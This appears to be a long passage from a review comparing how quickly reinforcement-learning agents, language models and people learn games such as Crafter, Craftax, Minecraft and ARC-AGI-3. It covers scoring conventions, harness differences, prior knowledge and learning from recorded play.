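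| 100 billion | 93% | 41.7% | 52.8% |
| Human experts | 52% | 12% | 8% |

The agent passed the experts' score somewhere between 10 and 100 million steps. It passed their diamond rate before a billion steps and their plant rate before 10 billion. The later rows are probably based on a few dozen episodes each, since the rates in the last row are all multiples of 1/36. Naderi and colleagues also recorded 10,000 new episodes with the agent trained for 10 billion steps. It collected a diamond in 35.0% of them, almost three times as often as the experts.

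This is good evidence that agents fall short at one million steps mostly because they have too little experience. A simple, fairly old method can learn everything in the game, given enough steps. But the result comes from a single training run, and the agent received symbolic input, so it did not have to recognise diamonds by sight, which DreamerV3 did poorly. EMERALD's results partly address the second problem, because it learned from images and collected a few diamonds after only ten million steps.

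The method also makes a large difference to how much experience an agent needs. EMERALD reached 58.1% after 10 million steps, about what the PPO agent reached after 100 million, even though EMERALD had the harder input. But both needed far more experience than a person. At the game's default speed of five steps a second, 100 million steps is about 230 days of nonstop play, and 10 billion steps is 63 years. A test of sample efficiency measures how much experience an agent needs, so a lack of experience doesn't excuse an agent's shortfall.

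More experience alone may not be enough for diamonds and plants, because the reward can favor an early death. In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the PPO agent died by walking into lava, nearly always when its food, water or energy was almost gone. In Craftax-Classic, dying in lava carries no penalty, whereas starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for each point of health lost. An agent that has already unlocked most achievements has little left to gain by staying alive, so it gets more reward by walking into lava than by starving.

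Naderi and colleagues trained another agent for 10 billion steps with a 2-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often than the first agent. Some of the first agent's failures were therefore a sensible response to its reward. When the experts didn't place furnaces, they were probably also responding sensibly to what they thought the goal was.

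### Why the published numbers don't line up

The results above come from different versions of the game and different ways of measuring.

| Player | Game and input | Episodes behind the return | Episodes behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Crafter, picture | One from each of five groups | All 100, recorded after practice |
| ITC | Craftax-Classic, picture | Those in the last 50,000 training steps | All training episodes |
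| EMERALD | Crafter, picture | Played after training | 256, played after training |
| PPO agent | Craftax-Classic, symbols | Not reported | Recent training episodes |

The largest difference is between scores that cover all of training and scores measured after it. EMERALD's 58.1% was measured after training, so it is not an official Crafter score, because Hafner's rules count every training episode. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes the official score as one that "pools the entire learning history" and reports an end-of-training result separately, which is the clearest way to present the two.

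EMERALD's measurement is the fairer one for comparison with people, since the experts' learning didn't count either. But its score can't be compared with ITC's 35.6%, because EMERALD had ten times as many steps and its score leaves out the episodes that lower a training-wide score. The paper doesn't report EMERALD's score after one million steps or its training-wide score after ten million, so it's unknown how much of the 22-point difference comes from each factor. EMERALD's lead over the experts is about 6 points rather than 7.6, because its score is calculated from one set of success rates, and the experts' rates treated the same way give 52%.

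Craftax-Classic may differ slightly from Crafter. Dedieu and colleagues call it a near-replica and mark every score that comes from the original. They also rebuilt an earlier agent that had no world model and ran it on Craftax-Classic. Its return was 47.4%, about the same as the 46.9% published for Crafter, but its score was 10.7% instead of 15.6%. DreamerV3's return was 47.2% on Craftax-Classic and 53.2% on Crafter. The first agent's lower score and DreamerV3's lower return could be due to how the agents were implemented rather than to the game. If the game is responsible, Craftax-Classic is harder, and the scores of M5 and ITC slightly understate how well they would do on Crafter. No one has recorded experts on Craftax-Classic, so the human score always comes from Crafter.

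The preprint of Dedieu and colleagues' paper reports a return of 67.4% for M5, and the conference version reports 69.7%. Kim and colleagues compared ITC with the preprint's figure. They explain that they used the "fast" variant of M5 because the "slow" one took too much compute to train, so the higher figure probably belongs to the slow variant. ITC's return is 5.0 points above the preprint's figure and 2.8 above the published one.

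Rerunning a method can also change its result. When Kim and colleagues trained M5 with their own code and M5's original settings, they got a score of 24.9% instead of 27.9%. That difference is larger than the gain from ITC's copying step.

The ± figures for ITC and the human experts measure different things. Kim and colleagues report ITC's score as 35.6 ± 0.9, where 0.9 is the standard error across ten training runs, a measure of how precisely the average is known. The experts' 6.8 is a standard deviation, and ITC's standard deviation would be about 2.9. Treating the two figures as equivalent makes the experts' play look seven times as variable as the agent's, when the true ratio is closer to two.

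### Full Craftax

Craftax-Classic is a much smaller version of Craftax, which has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies and a maximum return of 226. Agents make very little progress on the full game in one million steps.

| Agent | Return, % of maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent without a world model | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| M5 | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Simulus | 6.6% | not reported |
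| ITC | 7.1% | 2.4% |

ITC's 7.1% on Craftax is about 16 points, almost exactly what it earns on Craftax-Classic. Craftax extends that smaller game, so ITC probably learned the opening part and very little beyond it.

More training has not solved the game either. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent so far averaged 18% of the maximum, and cited a recording that shows a single person can complete the game. By September 2026, *GlyphBench* (2026) had reported that a language model called Astra reached 51.4% of the maximum reward in 2,304 steps on a text version of Craftax, though Astra had learned a great deal about the world before its first step.

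## Comparing how fast people and agents learn

Human experts scored 50.5% on Crafter, compared with 35.6% for ITC. To tell whether the experts also learned faster, a researcher first has to measure both sides' experience in the same unit.

### Turning steps into hours

Researchers usually count an agent's experience in steps and a person's in hours. The conversion is

hours = steps × frames per step / (frames per second × 3,600).

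At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, 100,000 Atari steps equal 6,667 seconds of play. Some papers state Atari budgets in frames and others in steps, and confusing the two makes the calculated play time wrong by a factor of four.

Crafter has no extra frames between steps, so converting steps to playing time requires only the default speed of Hafner's program for human players, which is five steps a second.

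| Experience | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 100,000 steps | 100,000 × 4 / 60 seconds | 1.85 |
| Atari, 200 million frames | 200,000,000 / 60 seconds | 926 |
| Crafter, one million steps | 1,000,000 / 5 seconds | 56 |
| Crafter, ten million steps | 10,000,000 / 5 seconds | 556 |
| The Crafter experts' 100 recorded episodes | 61,902 / 5 seconds | 3.4 |

If the experts' "several hours" of practice were between three and five, they used 54,000 to 90,000 steps each, or 5 to 9% of an agent's budget. M5 does not start training in imagined games until 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of play. The experts scored higher than the agents, and seem to have needed less than a tenth of the experience.

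This estimate is rough, because the experts may have changed the default speed. The program also has an option that makes the game wait for a key press, and if they used it, their hours can't be converted into steps. A person also makes fewer decisions than an agent over the same number of steps, because a person can hold down a key to cross a meadow, while an agent has to choose an action at every step.

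### What the step count leaves out

Two agents with the same step budget can do very different amounts of training. Over 100,000 steps, or 1.85 hours of play, BBF updates its network 800,000 times and DQN 25,000 times.

Imagined play doesn't count toward an agent's step budget either. If an agent with a world model imagines 15 steps ahead from every real step, it practises 16 steps for every one counted in its budget. Leaving out the imagined steps is defensible because the agent had to learn its simulator from the real ones, but they do take computing time.

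Researchers also train agents many times before publishing. Kim and colleagues tried four values for one of ITC's settings, and each value needed at least one complete training run. The published budget covers only the million steps of a single run. A person can't repeat their first attempt at a game with better settings.

The count for humans omits everything before the experiment. A 25-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 146,000 hours, nearly 80,000 times the playing time in the Atari budget of 100,000 steps. Little of that time went into video games, but it taught the player that objects persist, doors open and falling is usually bad. Some experiments try to remove this advantage by disguising the objects in a game.

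Environment steps are the right unit for measuring learning speed when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot that can break. When a game runs thousands of times faster than real time, the amount of computation may matter more, and researchers should report both steps and computation.

### Nine days against half an hour

Times reported for people and agents may measure different things, even when both are in hours. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reported in April 2025 that Dreamer, the DreamerV3 agent that also plays Crafter, needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond in Minecraft. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, so they look 430 to 650 times faster.

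But Dreamer's nine days cover learning from scratch, including every failed game before the first success. The expert's 20 to 30 minutes are the length of one game by someone who already knows how to find diamonds.

Dreamer's playing time per game also had a limit. The researchers reset the game every 30 minutes, so any game in which Dreamer found a diamond lasted at most that long.

| Player | From first contact to first diamond | One successful game |
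|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | About nine days | 30 minutes at most |
| Expert | Not reported | 20 to 30 minutes |

Dividing the top left cell by the bottom right one gives the ratio of 430 to 650. The two players are close in the right-hand column, but that column covers only successful games. If a trained agent found a diamond in one game out of ten, it would need about five hours of play per diamond. A comparison of playing time should therefore include both players' failed games.

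The left-hand column would show who learns faster, but it has no figure for humans. To get one, researchers would need to time people who had never seen Minecraft from when they start playing until they get their first diamond. The article mentions only that novices take longer than experts.

Dreamer and the human expert also had different help. Dreamer received a reward of +1 for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond, such as making planks, building a furnace and forging an iron pickaxe. The rewards signaled progress, but Dreamer had to discover the sequence itself, while an expert already knows it. Dreamer surely learned more slowly than a person would, since few people would need nine days of continuous play, but nobody has measured the difference.

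### Recording people's learning curves

*Reason to Play* is a recent study that followed people's progress from their first attempt at a game, and the approach goes back further.

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy, Xu and colleagues, 2017) compared people's scores over roughly their first 15 minutes on four Atari games (Frostbite, Venture, Amidar and Stargunner) with the learning curves of an improved DQN. People played well within minutes, while agents of that time needed hundreds of hours.

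The study is small, and 15 minutes is too short to show where people level off. Its agent also dates from before researchers focused on reducing the number of steps agents need to learn, so the agent's hundreds of hours of play overstate the gap between people and current agents. But a gap remains in some of these games, including Frostbite and Amidar, where ITC still scores far below the professional tester after 1.85 hours of play on each.

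Four years later, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula, Burga and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMPA, an agent that learns about as fast as people do. EMPA represents a game as a short program that lists the kinds of objects, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

EMPA starts with a large set of possible programs and a probability for each. If the player's character touches a green square and the square disappears, the programs that predicted this become more probable and the others become less probable. EMPA explores by deliberately moving toward objects whose effects are still uncertain. It plays by running the most probable program as a simulator and searching for a sequence of moves that wins.

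EMPA and people recruited online played 90 simple Atari-style games. EMPA learned about as efficiently as the people did, and both learned new games within minutes of play. Agents based on deep neural networks needed far more experience on the same games.

EMPA had two large advantages over those networks. It received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it never had to work out from pixels what an object was. The games were also written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its programs, so its candidates included a correct description of every game. EMPA shows that a machine can learn fast if it starts with the right concepts, but not how it could acquire them. It also could not play Crafter from images without extra work.

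By contrast, DeepMind's agent AdA learned its concepts from a huge amount of earlier practice. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks in a simulated 3D world. The rules differed between tasks, so players had to experiment to find out, for example, which two objects combine into a third.

Players had several tries at each task. AdA's network did not change during the test, so it could improve only by using its memory of earlier tries. Its score rose over the first few tries on about the same timescale as people's, which is minutes.

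Before the test, AdA had trained for billions of steps on other tasks in the same world, with the same controls and kinds of rules. It learns as fast as a person when measured from the start of the test, but far more slowly when measured from the start of training. Measuring from the start of the test treats the training as the agent's equivalent of a childhood, which is reasonable as long as the paper says so. But AdA's result then can't be compared with ITC's million steps, which are counted from an untrained network.

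### ARC-AGI-3

Each of these studies measures learning speed differently. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark whose official score measures learning speed. The benchmark has 135 small puzzle games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

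The designers tried to make the games equally unfamiliar to everyone by leaving out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and by avoiding similarities with existing games. The games wait for each action, so reaction time doesn't matter. One action means the same for a person and a machine, so the two can be compared without converting actions into hours.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although at least one tutorial level is easier than that. Random play therefore scores close to zero, so the score needs no random-play baseline like the one used on Atari.

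#### How the human baseline is set

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. (A separate ARC Prize post, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the number as 458.) Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people earned $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level.

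The bonus led a few people to rush through the games, dropping hard ones to try more easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions.

For each level, the researchers rank the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The baseline is the median finisher's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers is even. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize changed it after finding a level where a lucky early choice decided who could reach the lowest count.

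The baseline leaves out the many players who got stuck. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. Two of the twelve players finished the game sp80, so the baseline for its last level is the slower one's action count.

People can solve 100% of the games in the sense that somebody solved each one, but the typical tester did not finish the typical game. An agent that matches the baseline does as well as the median successful player, which is a higher standard than the average person. On levels that only two or three people finished, the baseline is also quite uncertain, since replacing one tester could have changed it a lot.

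The foundation also estimated the fewest actions each public game takes for someone who already understands it. Subtracting this estimate from the number of actions in the best first attempt gives the number spent finding out how the game works. The Minecraft comparison does not separate the two. The official score, however, uses only the total number of actions.

#### A worked example

ARC Prize scores an agent on each level by dividing the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squaring the ratio. It caps this score at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. The agent in the table is invented.

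| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.44, reduced to 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.25 + 2 + 3.45 + 1 + 0 = 6.70. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 44.7% for the game. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, but that share is 10/15, or 66.7%, so the score doesn't change. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

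The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32 and give this agent 48.1%. The paper's text and the online documentation both limit the level score to 1.15.

Because the ratio is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. But to save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

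It is hard to tell from a benchmark score below 100% how fast an agent learns. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes 1.58 times as many actions as the baseline also scores 40%. Publishing the number of levels completed beside the score would distinguish the two cases.

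#### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. New models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
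| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official launch test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official leaderboard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%.

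A separate competition requires open-source programs that run offline. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the standard harness, the model remembers only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Using the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness.

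A person playing under the standard harness's conditions would forget everything between moves except a page of notes. The human testers had their normal memories, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should cope with the standard harness as well, and now reports results with both.

Either figure is legitimate when compared with scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%.

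#### Does Astra learn faster than people?

On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even on games the systems could solve. They now report that once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

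This is much better evidence about learning speed than any score on Crafter, because the people and the agents were both new to the games and the researchers counted every action from the start. But a few things could still have biased the result.

Only actions that change the game count, so a model can reason at length before each move. People can too, but they have a 30-minute limit. GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run on the 55 games of the semi-private set cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The human testers cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. People would have been far ahead on a measure based on money.

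Developers also had time to prepare. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and suggests that training on similar puzzles may explain part of its gain. Opus 5 only tied with two other models on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. This doesn't prove that such training helped, and Astra's developers may not have used it, but a human tester who had practised on similar puzzles for weeks would not count as a first-time player.

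The low scores in the spring are also open to doubt, because slow learning may not have been their main cause. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that much of the early gap came from the models' difficulty reading the picture. It doesn't show that the model could have beaten the full benchmark, because the rewritten games were not identical to the originals and the public games are the easier ones.

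The foundation disagrees about the picture, citing a variant of the game tr87. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on it alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although it received the game in the same format both times. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with and without that harness. The harness let the model run its own code on past frames, which may have made the picture easier to analyse, so the two results are compatible. In both cases, changing how the model handled information closed most of a gap that looked like slow learning.

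We can infer very little from Astra's result about agents that learn a game from scratch. A language model already has knowledge from a huge amount of text, and the action count leaves out that training, just as it leaves out what human testers learned before the test. The closest thing to a from-scratch learner was StochasticGoose, which won a small 2025 preview contest with three hidden games. It was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, mostly by trying a great many actions, some of which might complete a level by chance. Like StochasticGoose, ITC and EMERALD would have to start with no knowledge of what a wall or a goal is.

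## Testing how much of the gap is prior knowledge

A person who opens Crafter for the first time recognises trees, water and cows, and can guess that the water is for drinking and that skeletons are dangerous. They only have to learn how Crafter differs from what they already know. ITC starts with random network weights, so it has to discover that the picture shows separate things, that one of them is the player, and that chopping works only beside a tree. The gap between their scores therefore reflects both how fast each one learns and how much each had left to learn.

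### Where fast learning comes from

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) accept that neural networks had matched or beaten people at some games, but argue that people learn differently. People build models of cause and effect to explain what happened, and they start from intuitive theories of physics and of other minds. They also make new ideas out of old ones, and their experience of learning earlier tasks helps them learn new ones faster. In Crafter, a player who has made a wood pickaxe and then a stone one will probably look for iron next without being told.

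*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, responds to the criticism that reinforcement learning with neural networks is too slow to resemble human learning. It agrees that the first such agents were slow and gives two reasons. The agents change their networks in small steps, because large changes would overwrite what they learned before. They also have a weak inductive bias, meaning they assume very little about the task in advance.

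To illustrate the second reason, suppose that a game's hidden rule is one of about a million possibilities, and that each experiment rules out half of those that remain. A learner that considers all of them needs 20 experiments. A learner that assumes the rule is among a particular thousand needs only 10, but it will never find the rule if that assumption is wrong.

Botvinick and colleagues describe a remedy for each problem. An agent can store past events and reuse the action that worked in the most similar one, so that a single experience helps immediately. An agent can also train slowly on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. The second idea comes from an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and had six tries with each pair. After many pairs, they needed only one try to learn which object to pick.

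Botvinick and colleagues stress that both remedies depend on a long period of slow learning beforehand. This rebuts the criticism that such agents must always learn slowly, but it leaves open whether score comparisons should count the earlier learning. AdA needed billions of steps of earlier learning before it could adapt within minutes. Lake and colleagues also include learning to learn in their list, so the two groups largely agree that a fast learner needs a good starting point. They differ more on how much of that starting point a designer has to supply.

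Researchers can't count a person's childhood experience in environment steps, but they can change what a player knows. They can hide the things that people recognise, or give an agent knowledge, and see how much the gap changes.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and took just under a minute, or about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played a version whose textures hid what everything was, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent with a bonus for exploring needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

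The agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people in the first version and 600 times as many in the second. People made more than 50 inputs a second, so the count must include every moment they held a key down, and it overstates how many decisions they made.

For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and a pink enemy. They made several versions that looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible, without telling them the goal. Each person played one version once, for at most 30 minutes, and earned a dollar for finishing.

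| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
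| As with the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge masked at once | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect.

The order in which people explored helps explain the slowdown. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. Those players could still see that the blocks were worth visiting, but the decoys removed that clue too. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, helps more than specific knowledge about keys and ladders. They add that infants acquire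 the more important kinds of knowledge earlier, although their ranking of importance rests on only a few versions of one game.

Masking a game might slow people down for reasons other than lost prior knowledge, as blurring the picture would. Dubey and colleagues therefore trained the agent on masked versions as a control. The full game was too hard for it, so they used versions of the small one. Hiding what the objects were, hiding them among decoys, or disguising the empty space made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike.

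The exception shows that even an agent that learns "from scratch" has some knowledge built in. The agent's network processes every part of an image in the same way, so it treats things that look alike as alike from the start. M5 has more built-in knowledge, because its designers lined up its image squares with Crafter's grid.

The experiment measures the gap imperfectly. People and the agent played games of different sizes, and the agent's results are averages over five successful training runs, excluding any that failed. Enough people gave up on the fully masked game that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard the game was.

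Full masking made people about 11 times slower. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 inputs, and the agent's 4 million would still be about 120 times as many. Prior knowledge still accounts for part of that remaining gap, because people kept their knowledge of gravity, arrow keys and the fact that games have goals.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

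### Giving a language model the manual

Researchers can also close the gap by giving the agent prior knowledge. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 read Hafner's paper about Crafter and then play the game. GPT-4 picked out the useful paragraphs and turned them into lists of goals, actions and requirements. During play, a separate program compared the screen with the game's stock images and wrote a description with details such as how many steps away the nearest tree was. Before each action, GPT-4 answered nine fixed questions, including which subtask mattered most and whether its requirements were met.

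SPRING scored 27.3% with an average return of 12.3, without any training steps. DreamerV3, the best earlier agent, scored 14.5% with a return of 11.7 after a million steps. SPRING's lead in score is partly because DreamerV3's score includes episodes from early in training, when it played badly. SPRING's return is only 5% higher. The manual and the model together replaced roughly the million steps that DreamerV3 needed. They would replace fewer steps for ITC, which had a return of about 13.9 after 500,000 steps.

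Wu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 only descriptions of the actions instead of the whole paper, and the return fell to 8.2. With no information about the game, it was 0.5, worse than random play. GPT-4 presumably knew a lot about Minecraft, but that didn't help until it had the rules of this game. The older GPT-3.5 had a return of only 3.3 with the full paper, so the paper is much more useful to a model that can reason about it.

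SPRING never placed a stone, because the Crafter paper doesn't describe this as useful. *AgentKit* (2024), which also tested a language model on Crafter, notes that the paper leaves out many crucial details because Hafner never meant it as a manual. Its agent also received a text description, including a list of the achievements still to unlock.

### Language models on Crafter in 2026

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) turned this kind of test into a benchmark of six games. The first prompt explains the rules and lists the actions. For each situation, the model receives a text description along with its last 16 observations, and replies with an action. If the reply isn't a valid action, the software substitutes a default one.

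BALROG measures the share of Crafter's 22 achievements that a model unlocks per episode. This weights every achievement equally, so it can't be compared with the Crafter score. The experts reach 63% on BALROG's measure.

| Player | Achievements unlocked per episode |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% |
| Human experts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% |
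| GPT-6 Astra | 76.8% |

The three lowest results come from the BALROG leaderboard, which *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reprints, and the two highest come from *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026). The test conditions differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But with no training steps in the game, GPT-6 Astra unlocked 16.9 achievements, three more than the experts averaged and slightly more than the largest DreamerV3 unlocked after ten million steps.

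That zero doesn't count the text Astra learned from, which very probably includes Hafner's paper and Crafter's code, because both have been public since 2021. Astra also reads a description of the screen, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a diamond, which was one of DreamerV3's problems.

Knowledge alone doesn't guarantee good play, either. Paglieri and colleagues found what they call a knowing-doing gap: GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food in the dungeon game NetHack, although it correctly called rotten food dangerous when asked. In *AutoMem*, a much weaker language model that kept notes in files unlocked 25.0% of Crafter's achievements. The same network unlocked 47.3% after a stronger model rewrote the prompts, the code and the layout of those files, and 51.4% after some training in how to use the notes. The low starting score therefore came largely from failing to keep track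 of the game. The improvement did use experience from Crafter, because the stronger model studied complete episodes to find out what went wrong.

### Copying recorded play

A manual gives an agent facts about a game, while recordings of a good player also give it skill, because it can learn to imitate what the player did in each situation.

The result depends heavily on the recordings. Sorokin and colleagues trained small language models on Crafter games played by a larger one, Qwen3.8-27B. Agents trained only by imitation, on 85,074 recorded decisions, unlocked 8.6 to 8.7 achievements per episode. Another agent started from 20,949 recorded decisions and then practised in the game, where it needed 4 to 6 million further steps to pass the larger model's reference score of 12 achievements. That is slower than ITC, which reached a return of 15.9 after a million steps without a teacher. A small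 agent that played from images unlocked 8.96 achievements after imitation and 19.19 after a billion decisions of its own.

Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, used far better teachers. They trained two expert agents for 10 billion steps each on Craftax-Classic, giving them the game's internal state instead of images. The rewards were designed to encourage survival in one expert and gathering in the other. They then recorded 20,000 of the experts' episodes, averaging 7,887 steps, and trained an agent called C-VPT to predict the experts' actions from images. About half the recorded actions did nothing, so they removed most of these but kept long waits that might serve a purpose, such as sheltering from zombies.

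Over 100 episodes after training, C-VPT scored 97.7%, nearly twice the human experts' published score, and had a return of 95.5% of the maximum. It took no steps in the game during training, but it learned from 142 million recorded steps. Its teachers had used 20 billion steps, about 127 years of play at the game's default speed, to become good enough to copy. The method is practical because a teacher that played this well took only about ten hours to train on one graphics card. For sample efficiency, though, the result shows only that an agent can copy a skill without repeating the experience that produced it.

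Park and colleagues also tested how well a plan substitutes for skill. The goal was to make an iron pickaxe within 300 steps from an empty inventory, and a hand-written planner supplied an ordered list of subgoals. With this plan, an instruction-following version of C-VPT succeeded in 44% of episodes, while SPRING, running on a newer language model, succeeded in 5%. The C-VPT version succeeded in only 22% when a language model did the planning, partly because that planner sometimes drew on knowledge of Minecraft, where players can pick up their tables and furnaces, unlike in Crafter.

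### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, recorded at 20 frames a second with every mouse movement and key press. The agent first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside the world model. It did not play the real game until its evaluation.

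Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 episodes of up to an hour, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11%. If every episode lasted the full hour, Dreamer 4 would have played about 140 hours per diamond, compared with about 20 minutes for an experienced person.

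All the DreamerV3 agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* found diamonds within 100 million environment steps, without any human recordings. The recordings that Dreamer 4 learned from therefore replaced up to 100 million steps, but they contain about 183 million frames. Dreamer 4 had more experience than DreamerV3, and that experience came from people who already knew how to get a diamond. Dreamer 4 also learned from labels that marked events in the recordings, and it received a fixed sequence of subtasks during evaluation.

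Dreamer 4 is efficient with data compared with other agents that learn from recordings. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT learned from 270,000 hours of video, about a hundred times as much, and mostly got no further than making sticks. Learning from recordings is also valuable for robots, which can do damage while they are still learning, and Hafner and colleagues have this use in mind.

### Does a zero-step result count as sample efficiency?

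Dorner's formula for sample efficiency, 1/S, is undefined for an agent that takes no steps, because S is zero. Such an agent's score is the starting point of a learning curve, and sample efficiency concerns how the curve rises from there.

It is more useful to report what the agent received and how many steps another agent needed for a similar result.

| Agent | What it received | Steps that a comparable agent used |
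|---|---|---|
| SPRING | The Crafter paper, descriptions of the screen and GPT-4's general knowledge | About 1 million (DreamerV3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Descriptions of the screen and much more general knowledge | About 10 million (the largest DreamerV3) |
| C-VPT | 142 million recorded steps | 10 billion (each of its teachers) |
| Dreamer 4, in Minecraft | 183 million recorded frames with actions and event labels | Up to 100 million (DreamerV3) |

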